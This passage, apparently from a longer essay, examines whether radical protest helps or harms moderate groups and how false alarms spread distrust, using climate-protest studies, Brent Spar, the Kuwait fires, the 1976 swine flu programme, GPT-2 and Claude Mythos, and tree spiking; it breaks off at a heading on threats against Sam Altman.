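British readers supported the peaceful group more when it appeared beside a violent one, but they also rated it as slightly *more* extreme (2.32 against 2.08), which doesn't fit the yardstick explanation. They seem to have associated it with some of the violence while still preferring it to the violent group. So a comparison can win a group supporters and still slightly damage its image.

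In the second experiment, 455 Americans read an article about campaigners against fracking in Utah. Support for the peaceful group was slightly higher (by 0.16) when the other group was violent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers supported the violent group less when it was paired with a peaceful group than with another violent one (1.91 against 2.70). People who sympathised with environmental causes did support the peaceful group significantly more when the other group was violent, and unsympathetic people did not, but the difference between the two kinds of reader could be due to chance. Dasch and colleagues suggest that one reason for the weaker result is that the American article said the two groups had once been one group and had split over tactics, which may have made readers link them.

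*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, December 2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03). Participants recognized that the violent group was violent, so the article worked as intended. The sample differed from the original in nationality and included fewer women and fewer conservatives.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect on support for the moderate group (d) |
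|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 |
| Kane, catering again | 127 | 0.03 |

Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50. The results from 127 people are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The replication therefore casts serious doubt on the large British result but provides very little evidence about an effect of 0.14, which would take about 1,600 people to test properly. The average effect across the five experiments, weighted by size, is about 0.17, and nearly four fifths of the participants were in experiments run by one research team. The effect is probably real under these conditions, but it is small.

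The conditions also favour contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about one group immediately after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and meets a moderate campaigner in June may remember only that climate activists block roads.

### The Just Stop Oil panel

A protest in November 2022 let researchers test the effect outside an experiment. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, planned a week of disruption on the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before activists began climbing onto the gantries above the road. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the survey was Friends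 of the Earth.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

All four rises were statistically significant. The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. But COP27, the United Nations climate summit, ran from 6 to 18 November, so the averages alone can't show what effect the protests had. Social Change Lab thinks the summit probably explains most of the rise in support for climate policies, which was the largest change in opinion.

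The case for a radical flank effect depends on differences between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, with each extra point of awareness associated with 0.14 points more identification with the group and 0.09 points more support for it. Awareness had no significant link with support for climate policies, and the estimate was slightly negative. Social Change Lab argues that news about the summit would have raised support for policies too, so the link with Friends of the Earth must come from the protests.

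That argument has some force, but the study didn't randomly assign people to hear about Just Stop Oil. People who followed the news closely that fortnight may have learned more about all environmental groups. The survey also asked about both groups together, which Social Change Lab concedes could have sharpened the contrast.

Even if the link were entirely causal, it would explain only part of the change. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, and multiplying this by 0.09 gives a gain in support of about 0.02 points, out of a total rise of 0.06. By this rough calculation, the protests account for about a third of Friends of the Earth's gain, or less than one percentage point of the public. The title of the study's published version, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), is suitably careful. The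 panel is good evidence that a week of unpopular disruption did not seriously hurt a well-known moderate group, and weaker evidence that it helped.

Just Stop Oil stayed unpopular. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that only 16 per cent of the British public viewed it favourably in 2023. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout the group's three-year campaign. They describe the survey evidence for a radical flank effect as very small, and think it is still uncertain how the group's unpopularity affected the wider movement.

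### Evidence from Germany

German polls seem to contradict the British panel. Support for the climate movement had halved by May 2023, after more than a year of road blockades by Last Generation. Clean Energy Wire reported that the pollsters found every part of society had become more critical, and only 8 per cent of people sympathised with the blockades. But the question about support covered the climate movement in general. Based on the Barschel experiment, we would expect assimilation for such a broad category, even if people thought no worse of a particular group within it.

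The timing also suggests that the blockades were not the only cause of the loss of support. Clean Energy Wire reports that climate groups had been losing sympathy in the German media since the end of 2020, more than a year before the blockades began. More in Common's polling did show support partly recovering by early 2024, and Last Generation announced that January that it would stop blocking roads, which is consistent with the blockades having done damage. But in an October 2025 YouGov poll, 57 per cent of Germans did not support frequent protests by Fridays for Future, the large moderate group known for its school strikes. The figure was 49 per cent a year earlier, according to Baltic News' *German appetite for climate protests waning*. Something other than road blockades must have contributed to that fall in support.

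Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, tried to isolate the effect of individual protests. The study used a large German survey to compare people interviewed in the two weeks before and after a Last Generation protest in their area with people interviewed elsewhere on the same days. Support for the Green Party was 1.3 percentage points higher after a protest, but the margin of error was about six points either way, so the protests could have substantially raised or lowered support. Only 29 protests met the conditions for the comparison. The method also removes any change that happened across the whole country at once, and most Germans saw the blockades on the news rather than in person. The study therefore can't show whether Last Generation caused the national decline.

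Streyczek found that support for the Greens and worry about the environment rose one or two days before the protests, so the protests cannot have caused the rise. More likely, some piece of news affected both the public and the activists. This is a problem for any study that compares opinion before and after a protest, including the one on Just Stop Oil.

The most detailed evidence on how one group's protests affect another comes from Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets by their attitude to Fridays for Future. They then tested whether recent coverage of Last Generation predicted a different attitude than recent coverage of Fridays for Future did.

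| Change in the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10 recent articles on Last Generation | +7% | −5% |
| Per 10 recent articles on Fridays for Future | −10% | +4% |

Readers of left-leaning outlets thus showed contrast, while readers of right-leaning outlets showed assimilation. News articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. This was only because journalists seemed to tire of the moderate group when they wrote about it often. Coverage of Last Generation did not make journalists more favourable to Fridays for Future.

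The gains among left-leaning readers did not last. Over the whole period, every 100 articles on Fridays for Future were associated with 14 per cent higher odds of a favourable comment, compared with 7 per cent for Last Generation. People who write comments are unusually engaged in politics, so the split among ordinary readers may be smaller. Simpson and colleagues found no difference in how Republicans and Democrats reacted to a radical flank. The Just Stop Oil panel showed a hint of the German pattern, though, since people who already disliked Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies less if they knew more about Just Stop Oil.

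### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Research on whole campaigns is just as divided, as the review by Dasch and colleagues shows. Chenoweth and Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns with and without armed groups alongside them, and found no significant difference in their success. Belgioioso and colleagues found that radical flanks helped campaigns make progress. Tompkins found the same, but also found that governments became more likely to repress moderates along with radicals.

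Studies of voters and public support are mostly less encouraging for moderates. Muñoz and Anduiza found that an unexpected riot reduced support for the anti-austerity movement in Barcelona. Farrer and Klein found that the US Green Party won fewer votes near places where radical environmentalists had committed sabotage. The exception is a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, in which Shuman and colleagues estimated that conservatives supported the protesters' policy goals more if nearby protests had been a mix of peaceful and violent.

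Omar Wasow and Haines both studied Black protest in the 1960s but reached opposite conclusions. Wasow found that violent protests shifted public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and led more white people to vote Republican. Both can be right, because a donor alarmed by the radicals could give money to the Urban League, while a voter had to choose between parties and could not vote for the movement's moderate wing.

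### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the outcomes. Radical acts nearly always make the radical group less popular. They may slightly help a moderate group that people can name and choose, and usually have little effect on how much people worry about the problem. A German panel study cited in *Out of the labs and into the streets* found that concern about climate change rose by a similar amount after protests, whatever form the protests took. The clearest harm is to things that radicals and moderates share, such as the movement's general name, its allies in elections and the laws on protest. Berglund and colleagues note that Britain's Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify new restrictions on protest. Such restrictions can also apply to a moderate group whose reputation has improved.

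Tactics matter too, but the evidence does not show that violence consistently hurts moderates or that peaceful disruption consistently helps them. In several experiments, people favoured moderates after reading about thrown stones or an injured guard. Outside experiments, riots and sabotage have more often been associated with losses. The target may matter as much as the amount of force. Social Change Lab found no sign that Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022 reduced support for climate policies. It speculates that this was because activists had blocked oil depots, which disrupted the public less than their later protests on the M25. None of the experiments described an attempt to kill anyone, so they are a poor guide to events such as the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

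Experiments probably differ most from real life in how well people can tell the factions apart. An experimenter names each group and describes it in a separate paragraph. British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, and most of their coverage of Just Stop Oil was about the disruption. Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people and found that 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. People who know so little about the radicals may not know which other groups are unconnected to them.

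Opponents have an interest in blurring the difference between moderates and radicals. Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues expect that such claims, if people believed them, would weaken the contrast between the two groups and could turn it into assimilation, where people judge moderates as they judge radicals. Moderates can try to make the difference clearer by publicly separating themselves from the radicals, and researchers in Austria have tested this approach in an experiment.

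Friends of the Earth started with large advantages, since half the British public said they supported it before the M25 protests. Social Change Lab warns that a radical flank may help less in movements where outsiders can't easily tell the factions apart. The AI safety movement is much smaller than the climate movement, and its groups often share funders and staff. Few of them are well known enough for the public to judge them by comparison with a radical group.

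## Wrong warnings about Brent Spar, the Kuwait oil fires and swine flu

A group can lose credibility without breaking any law. Suppose the Valley Institute, whose engineers have never blocked a road, announces that the dam will burst by spring, and it is still standing in June. Residents can fairly trust the Institute less, because people who understand dams are right about them more often than people who don't, so a wrong prediction is some evidence that the Institute understands them poorly. It is harder to say how much trust the Institute should lose, and whether River Watch should lose any.

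### How a missed warning lowers trust

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the Institute is a reliable source. Dam failures are hard to predict, so even reliable sources miss 60 per cent of the time, meaning that they warn of a disaster that doesn't come. Unreliable sources miss 95 per cent of the time. After one miss, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the Institute is reliable:

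(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.42 / 0.705 ≈ 0.60

The resident's trust falls by only ten points because most warnings from both kinds of source are wrong. A warning that comes true is much more informative. Warnings from reliable sources come true 40 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent for unreliable sources, so one correct warning would raise trust from 0.70 to 0.95.

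Spillover begins when the resident stops keeping a separate record for each group. Suppose three groups have each missed once, and the resident treats them all as one source, "the dam people", with one level of reliability:

(0.7 × 0.6³) / (0.7 × 0.6³ + 0.3 × 0.95³) = 0.151 / 0.408 ≈ 0.37

A fourth group that has never issued a warning now starts at a credibility of 0.37 if the resident counts it as one of the dam groups. If the resident kept a separate record for each group, the first three would each be at 0.60 and the newcomer would still be at 0.70, so it has lost almost half its credibility because of other groups' mistakes.

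Pooling the groups is reasonable if they use the same methods, because one group's record is then evidence about the others. But groups that share methods often share data too. If all three read the same faulty gauge, they made one mistake between them, and trust should stop falling at 0.60. A resident who pools the groups and also treats every repetition of the warning as a new failure counts that mistake three times. This error is more likely when dozens of organisations in a movement repeat a single forecast.

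Experiments support the first equation. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, some with advice from a computer aid. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms in the normal version (64 per cent), and 38 of 56 in a version with nine extra false alarms (68 per cent). People who saw the extra false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, but the difference in false alarm rates was also small. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that agencies can reduce scepticism about both a warning and its source by being transparent.

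The salting experiment had only one adviser, who warned repeatedly, so it doesn't show how readily people judge several advisers by their combined record. When people do this, one adviser's false alarm becomes a problem for the whole movement.

### Why a sound warning usually looks wrong

Now suppose the Institute says, correctly, that the dam has a 10 per cent chance of bursting in the next ten years. A flood would cost £500 million, so the expected loss is £50 million. Repairs would cost £10 million, so the county should pay for them. If the county doesn't repair the dam, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will hold and residents will remember a false alarm. If the county does repair it, the dam will hold, and some residents will ask why £10 million was spent on a dam that was fine.

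One miss is very weak evidence that people who make this kind of forecast are unreliable. Suppose bad engineers would also have said 10 per cent when the true chance was 1 per cent. The dam holds 90 per cent of the time if the engineers are good and 99 per cent of the time if they are bad, so a resident who sees it hold should lower their trust from 0.70 to 0.68. A group that says the dam *will* burst risks losing much more trust. If reliable groups are wrong about such predictions one time in ten, and unreliable groups nine times in ten, a miss cuts trust from 0.70 to 0.21.

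Campaigners often say that a disaster could happen and let their audience believe that it will. Before Greenpeace had its present name, its founders campaigned against an American nuclear test in Alaska by warning of earthquakes and tidal waves. In *Greenpeace*, Pearce (1996) quotes one of them, Robert Hunter, admitting that they had painted "a rather extravagant picture", although they had said only that these things could happen. Hunter added that children across Canada were having nightmares about bombs.

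Stating a probability may protect a source's reputation. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people made better decisions and followed the advice more when the forecast included the probability of freezing, whereas slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. People may also be fairly forgiving of false alarms about rare events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much laboratory participants would pay for warnings with different error rates. When the bad event was unlikely, false alarms reduced that amount by less than the theory predicted. However, participants knew the probability of the event in advance, and nobody knows the probability of a nuclear winter or an AI catastrophe.

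### Greenpeace and Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April, and drivers in several European countries boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Greenpeace said its samples indicated 5,500 tons of oil on board. Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace UK, wrote to Shell's board about the result on 19 June, and Shell abandoned its plan the next day.

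Greenpeace's figure was wrong because its sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe and never entered the storage tank. Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995) reported the mistake when Melchett apologised to Shell in September. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) adds that activists could not sample two other tanks because oily sludge had blocked the vents. Melchett said Greenpeace had often called its results provisional, but accepted that the letter to Shell's board had not. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian inspection company, later found 75 to 100 tonnes of oil in an independent inventory, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995). Shell had estimated 53 tonnes, which was too low by a factor of up to two. Greenpeace's estimate was too high by a factor of more than fifty.

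If this mistake had damaged the reputation of environmental groups in general, surveys should show it. ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* (2003) gives 1993 and 1996 results for a question about how much people trusted various groups to help Britain make the right decisions about the environment.

| Trusted group | "A lot", 1993 | "A lot", 1996 | "A lot" or "some", 1993 | "A lot" or "some", 1996 |
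|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 25% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Scientists | 11% | 15% | 69% | 69% |
| The government | 3% | 3% | 49% | 51% |

Strong trust in environmental groups rose by 12 points, more than chance would be likely to produce even if only 400 people answered each survey. Scientists gained 4 points and the government none, so ARK's figures don't reflect a general rise in trust. The question asked about environmental groups as a category, where the Barschel experiment would lead us to expect assimilation. But two surveys in one part of the United Kingdom can't show what caused the rise. Trust could have been even higher in early 1995 and fallen after the apology, or Greenpeace's protests against French nuclear tests that year could have offset the harm.

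Other surveys found environmental groups well regarded. O'Riordan (*Judging experts by the company they keep*, 1997) asked people in Norwich whom they would trust to tell the truth about risks. Scientists from environmental organisations scored 80 per cent, scientists in general about 60 per cent and the government 12 per cent. In spring 1997, Huxham and Sumner (*Emotion, Science and Rationality*, 1999) gave 350 Edinburgh students a short factual account of the Brent Spar dispute. The students mostly sided with Greenpeace's political position, and those studying science were no more sympathetic to Shell than those studying arts or languages. The 24 engineering students were closer to Shell's view.

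The error may have done so little damage partly because the campaign never depended on it. Huxham and Sumner interviewed eight leading figures from Greenpeace, Shell and marine science, and none of them thought the direct harm from sinking this one buoy was important. Greenpeace objected to the precedent it would set for dumping other waste at sea. Its opponents were also poorly placed to exploit the mistake. *The Brent Spar Controversy* (Löfstedt and Renn, 1997) attributes much of the uproar to public distrust of Shell and the government. Drivers deciding whom to believe were comparing Greenpeace with them, so Greenpeace could lose some trust and still be the more trusted side.

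Journalists and scientists were harsher, but much of their criticism came before anyone knew about the stuck equipment. Within days of Shell's retreat, the journal *Nature* called Greenpeace's scientific arguments shallow. In August, broadcasters at the Edinburgh television festival complained that the campaign had "conned" them. Greenpeace UK's programme director rejected that accusation in Rose (1995), *Brent Spar hangover*. After the apology, The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* called the error a stupid mistake but gave Greenpeace credit for admitting it, which it said governments seldom did. Officials did not turn against the cause. In 1998 the governments that regulate dumping in the north-east Atlantic permanently banned dumping steel installations at sea, and Environment & Society Portal's *Brent Spar Campaign* says the protest strongly influenced that decision.

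Some later accounts describe much greater damage. In November 1995 European Voice (1995) mentioned Greenpeace's apology and staff cuts together, as though both were signs of a hollow victory. Pearce shows that Greenpeace's membership and income were already falling in mid-1994, when its leaders tried to sack staff, and that the Brent Spar campaign revived the organisation. Ten years after the campaign, Karsten Smid of Greenpeace Germany recalled that the group's credibility with the public had suffered badly. Smid was in a position to know, and Greenpeace took the problem seriously enough to set up a research department and require two independent laboratories to confirm measurements before publication. But *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (Mösch, 2005), which reports Smid's comments, wrongly places the admission of error shortly before Shell gave in, when it came more than two months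 afterwards. Reuters Events gives the final amount of oil as about 10 tonnes, far below what the inspectors found. Greenpeace probably did lose some credibility, at least among journalists, but no survey shows that other environmental groups did.

### Carl Sagan and the Kuwait oil fires

Carl Sagan's forecast about Kuwait came closer to hurting other researchers' reputations, because he had publicly tied it to a theory they shared. In 1983 Sagan, an astronomer well known from television, and four colleagues had argued that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". By January 1991 Iraq had invaded Kuwait and was threatening to burn its oil wells. Sagan wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the theory, according to the Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed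 To Bring Doomsday* (1992). On the television programme *Nightline*, he compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" and crop failures in Europe and North America. He also said on the programme that severe harm to South Asia seemed to be "in the cards" (quoted in Zimmer, 1992).

Other scientists disagreed from the start. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* describes predictions ranging from a slight local chill to a global catastrophe, while some people expected carbon dioxide from the fires to warm the planet.

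Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the land beneath it, but harvests in South Asia did not fail. Sagan had been wrong about how high the smoke would rise. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years. Very little of Kuwait's smoke got that high. Sagan acknowledged the mistake a few years later in *The Demon-Haunted World*, where he used the forecast as an example of how scientists get things wrong.

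The failed prediction was some evidence against nuclear winter but did not refute it. The theory depends on a series of estimates: how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high the soot would rise, how long it would stay there and how the climate would respond. The Kuwait fires tested only the middle estimates, and they were separate oil fires in a desert, whereas a burning city can form a single firestorm with a much stronger updraught. Peter Hobbs, an atmospheric scientist who studied the Kuwaiti smoke for the US National Science Foundation, concluded only that some of the numbers behind nuclear winter were "probably a little overblown". Sagan's colleagues could fairly have argued that the fires were a poor test, but Sagan had told newspaper readers that they might demonstrate the theory, which made that argument sound like an excuse.

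Critics used the forecast against people who had nothing to do with it. Fred Singer, a physicist who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, later wrote for the Independent Institute that nuclear winter was "politics disguised as science". He also wrote that working on it had been useful for research on global warming, another subject on which he opposed the mainstream view. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) retold the story 27 years after the fires, during the French protests against fuel taxes, and mocked the attempt to represent the Earth's climate with the simple model of 1983. Climate researchers in 2018 used very different models and had made no forecast about Kuwait. Climategate, the 2009 theft of climate scientists' emails, was more useful to opponents of climate policy than the Kuwait forecast.

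It is much harder to show that the forecast harmed nuclear winter researchers. Sagan's reputation had suffered years earlier. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, conservatives and fellow scientists attacked him after he presented the theory in a popular magazine in 1983, some of the scientists because they resented his using his fame for advocacy. By 1986 two climate scientists had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be milder than first thought. The end of the Cold War then gave governments a reason to lose interest regardless of what happened in Kuwait. Interest and research funding collapsed, according to defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of a 2024 report from Johns Hopkins University. With so many other causes, a reader can't tell how much the forecast about the oil fires contributed to the decline.

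The nuclear winter theory survived the failed Kuwait prediction. From 2007 some of the original researchers and new colleagues tested it with modern climate models, and found that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause serious cooling. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere and rose further as sunlight heated the soot, which had not happened in Kuwait. Researchers now disagree mostly about the amounts of soot and cooling. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a similar war between India and Pakistan and found far less cooling, largely because its simulated fires put much less soot into the stratosphere.

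In 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), identified major uncertainties at every stage from the explosions to their effects on society, and recommended that government agencies fund systematic comparisons between models. The committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The United Nations has also appointed a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. Governments don't usually commission studies like these on a discredited idea, so any reputational damage from the wrong Kuwait warnings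 seems to have slowed the research without ending it.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In 1976 American health officials gave a wrong warning about swine flu and also used their authority badly. In February that year a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. About 200 other soldiers at Fort Dix had caught the new virus. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March and asked Congress for $135 million.

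The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2 to 20 per cent, but in his memo Sencer called a pandemic a strong possibility and gave no figure. Even that qualification was gone by the time the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

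Preparing was still sensible. A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 20,000 lives, which easily justifies spending $135 million. The dispute was over whether to vaccinate people before the virus had appeared anywhere else. Some advisers preferred to make the vaccine and store it. Sencer's side answered that flu could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, so stockpiled vaccine would arrive too late. That argument was serious in March but weaker by October, when vaccinations began, because no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix.

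About 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. Few people would have refused a risk that small during a pandemic, but no pandemic came, so the paralysis was the programme's only visible result. The federal government had accepted legal liability because manufacturers' insurers would not, and it paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

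Sencer lost his job within weeks of the change of president in January 1977. This is the clearest documented harm to a health official, but it isn't spillover, because he was responsible for the decision. The record of the following years doesn't fit very well with the claim, often made by later writers, that the affair destroyed Americans' trust in vaccination. Mathews's successor, Joseph Califano, launched a national campaign for childhood vaccination in 1977, and by the early 1980s more than 90 per cent of children starting school had their main vaccinations. Laws that required vaccination for school entry explain much of that success, so it is a weak measure of trust, but the department could clearly still run a large programme. Many people also doubted the swine flu vaccine before anything went wrong. A Gallup poll in late summer 1976 found that nearly everyone had heard of the programme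 but only about half intended to take part.

When a different swine flu virus spread around the world in 2009, only about a quarter of Americans took the vaccine. Some commentators blamed memories of 1976. But most doses arrived after the autumn wave of infections had peaked, and the disease was milder than people had feared, either of which could explain the low demand on its own.

The affair had a better-documented effect on how officials prepared for the next threat. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that governments decide separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to use it, and state in advance what evidence would change the plan. In 2009 federal officials ordered vaccine first, decided on mass vaccination later, and watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome. Sencer, who defended the 1976 decision for the rest of his life, drew a different lesson. In a 2006 article, he and his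 former colleague Donald Millar argued that officials must be willing to risk their own reputations when lives are at stake.

The opposite danger is that officials who remember a false alarm keep quiet about the next threat. In 2013, when a dangerous bird flu was infecting people in China, American officials said fairly little about a possible pandemic. The blog Healthcare Economist suggested that they were protecting the CDC's credibility after earlier flu threats had turned out milder than predicted. This is speculation about motives, and the blog's list of earlier threats does not include the 1976 swine flu. If the blog is right, trust surveys would not show this harm, because the public would not know that officials had held back a warning.

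### GPT-2 and later warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

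Critics remember OpenAI as having declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase came from headlines. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and argued that researchers would need rules for publishing more powerful models. It had warned about what could happen and taken a modest precaution, so by the earlier calculation its reputation should have suffered very little when the warning didn't come true. But The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that some AI researchers suspected a publicity stunt from the beginning. OpenAI released the full model nine months after the announcement, which made it easy for them to argue this.

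Seven years later, critics used the story of GPT-2 against a different company, Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at hacking. RubicOnline (2026) reminded readers that OpenAI had once made a similar announcement and that the feared apocalypse had not followed. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, cited GPT-2 as proof that the routine was old and wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus also complains that the company had merely added some guardrails.

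Anthropic is connected to GPT-2 through its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Readers therefore have some basis for treating the two warnings as coming partly from the same source, and more basis than they would have for extending the blame to academics or charities that have never sold a model.

The evidence for the second warning is far stronger. The Decoder notes that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to have finished all 32. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners'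 exercises.

These results show that AI companies' warnings are not always empty. They don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous, and OpenAI's fears about it did not come true. They are also little evidence of the companies' motives, which are Marcus's main complaint, because a company that wanted attention would be glad to have a truly alarming model to announce. The public release in June is weaker evidence of insincerity than Marcus suggests, because selected organisations had already had two months to look for flaws in their software, and Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

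A listener who lowers their trust in Anthropic because of OpenAI's miss should, to be consistent, raise their trust in both companies when Anthropic's warning holds up. With the numbers used earlier, one miss followed by one hit takes trust from 0.70 to 0.60 and then to 0.92. But trust recovers this way only if the listener accepts test results as a hit. Someone who is waiting for a catastrophic cyberattack will count the Mythos warning as another false alarm, even if the restrictions prevented such an attack.

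## Tree spiking and the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

A movement can be blamed for a violent act even if the public never finds out who committed it. This happened to Earth First!, a loose network of radical American environmentalists, after a man nearly died in a sawmill in 1987.

### George Alexander and Earth First!

Tree spiking means driving metal into trees so that logging companies won't risk sawing them. Earth First! had promoted it for years, and its co-founder Dave Foreman had edited *Ecodefense*, a sabotage manual that included instructions. Supporters of the tactic said it would make logging unprofitable without hurting anyone.

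On 8 May 1987 George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, was sawing a redwood log when the blade hit a spike and broke apart. A piece smashed his jaw and knocked out many of his teeth. The company and much of the press blamed Earth First!

The evidence for this was weak. Nobody claimed responsibility, and prosecutors never charged anyone. The log came from a fairly young tree, while Earth First! campaigned mainly for old forests. Suspicion later fell on a man who owned land near the logging site and had no known link to the group. Much of this comes from Judi Bari, an Earth First! organiser who interviewed Alexander and published *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* in 1993. Bari had an interest in clearing the group, though she also opposed the tactic. Alexander told her that the blade was in such bad condition that he nearly stayed at home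 that day, so the mill may have been partly at fault.

Still, people had some reason to suspect Earth First!. A group that publishes instructions for a dangerous act is an obvious suspect when someone gets hurt that way, and it may bear some responsibility even if the culprit was a stranger who had read the manual. Foreman also responded badly, calling the injury unfortunate but saying he was more concerned about old forests and their wildlife.

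In April 1990 Earth First! groups in northern California and southern Oregon publicly gave up tree spiking. Bari was trying to build an alliance with mill workers, the people most likely to be hurt, and one of them had challenged her to renounce the tactic. The decision bound only those groups, and activists elsewhere continued to defend spiking.

Bari still came under suspicion. On 24 May 1990 a bomb exploded in her car in Oakland, badly injuring her and slightly injuring fellow activist Darryl Cherney. Police arrested both of them on suspicion of carrying the bomb, but prosecutors never brought charges. In 2002 a jury awarded Cherney and Bari's estate $4.4 million because FBI agents and Oakland police had violated Bari's and Cherney's rights. The reputation of Earth First! may have led investigators to misread the evidence, but Bari and Cherney believed the agents were deliberately trying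 to discredit the group.

There is much less evidence that tree spiking harmed moderate environmentalists. The Sierra Club, a far larger and law-abiding group, grew from roughly 360,000 members in 1985 to more than 500,000 in 1990. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 probably explains some of that growth, and the club might have grown faster without the spiking. In November 1990 about 48 per cent of California's voters backed an initiative to restrict logging, compared with about 36 per cent for a broader environmental initiative on the same ballot. The two differed in cost and scope, but if tree spiking had turned voters against forest protection, we would expect the logging initiative to have done worse. Farrer and Klein, however, found that the Green Party lost votes near acts of environmental sabotage, so the effect on moderates remains uncertain.

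### The Stop AI threats and the attack on Altman's home

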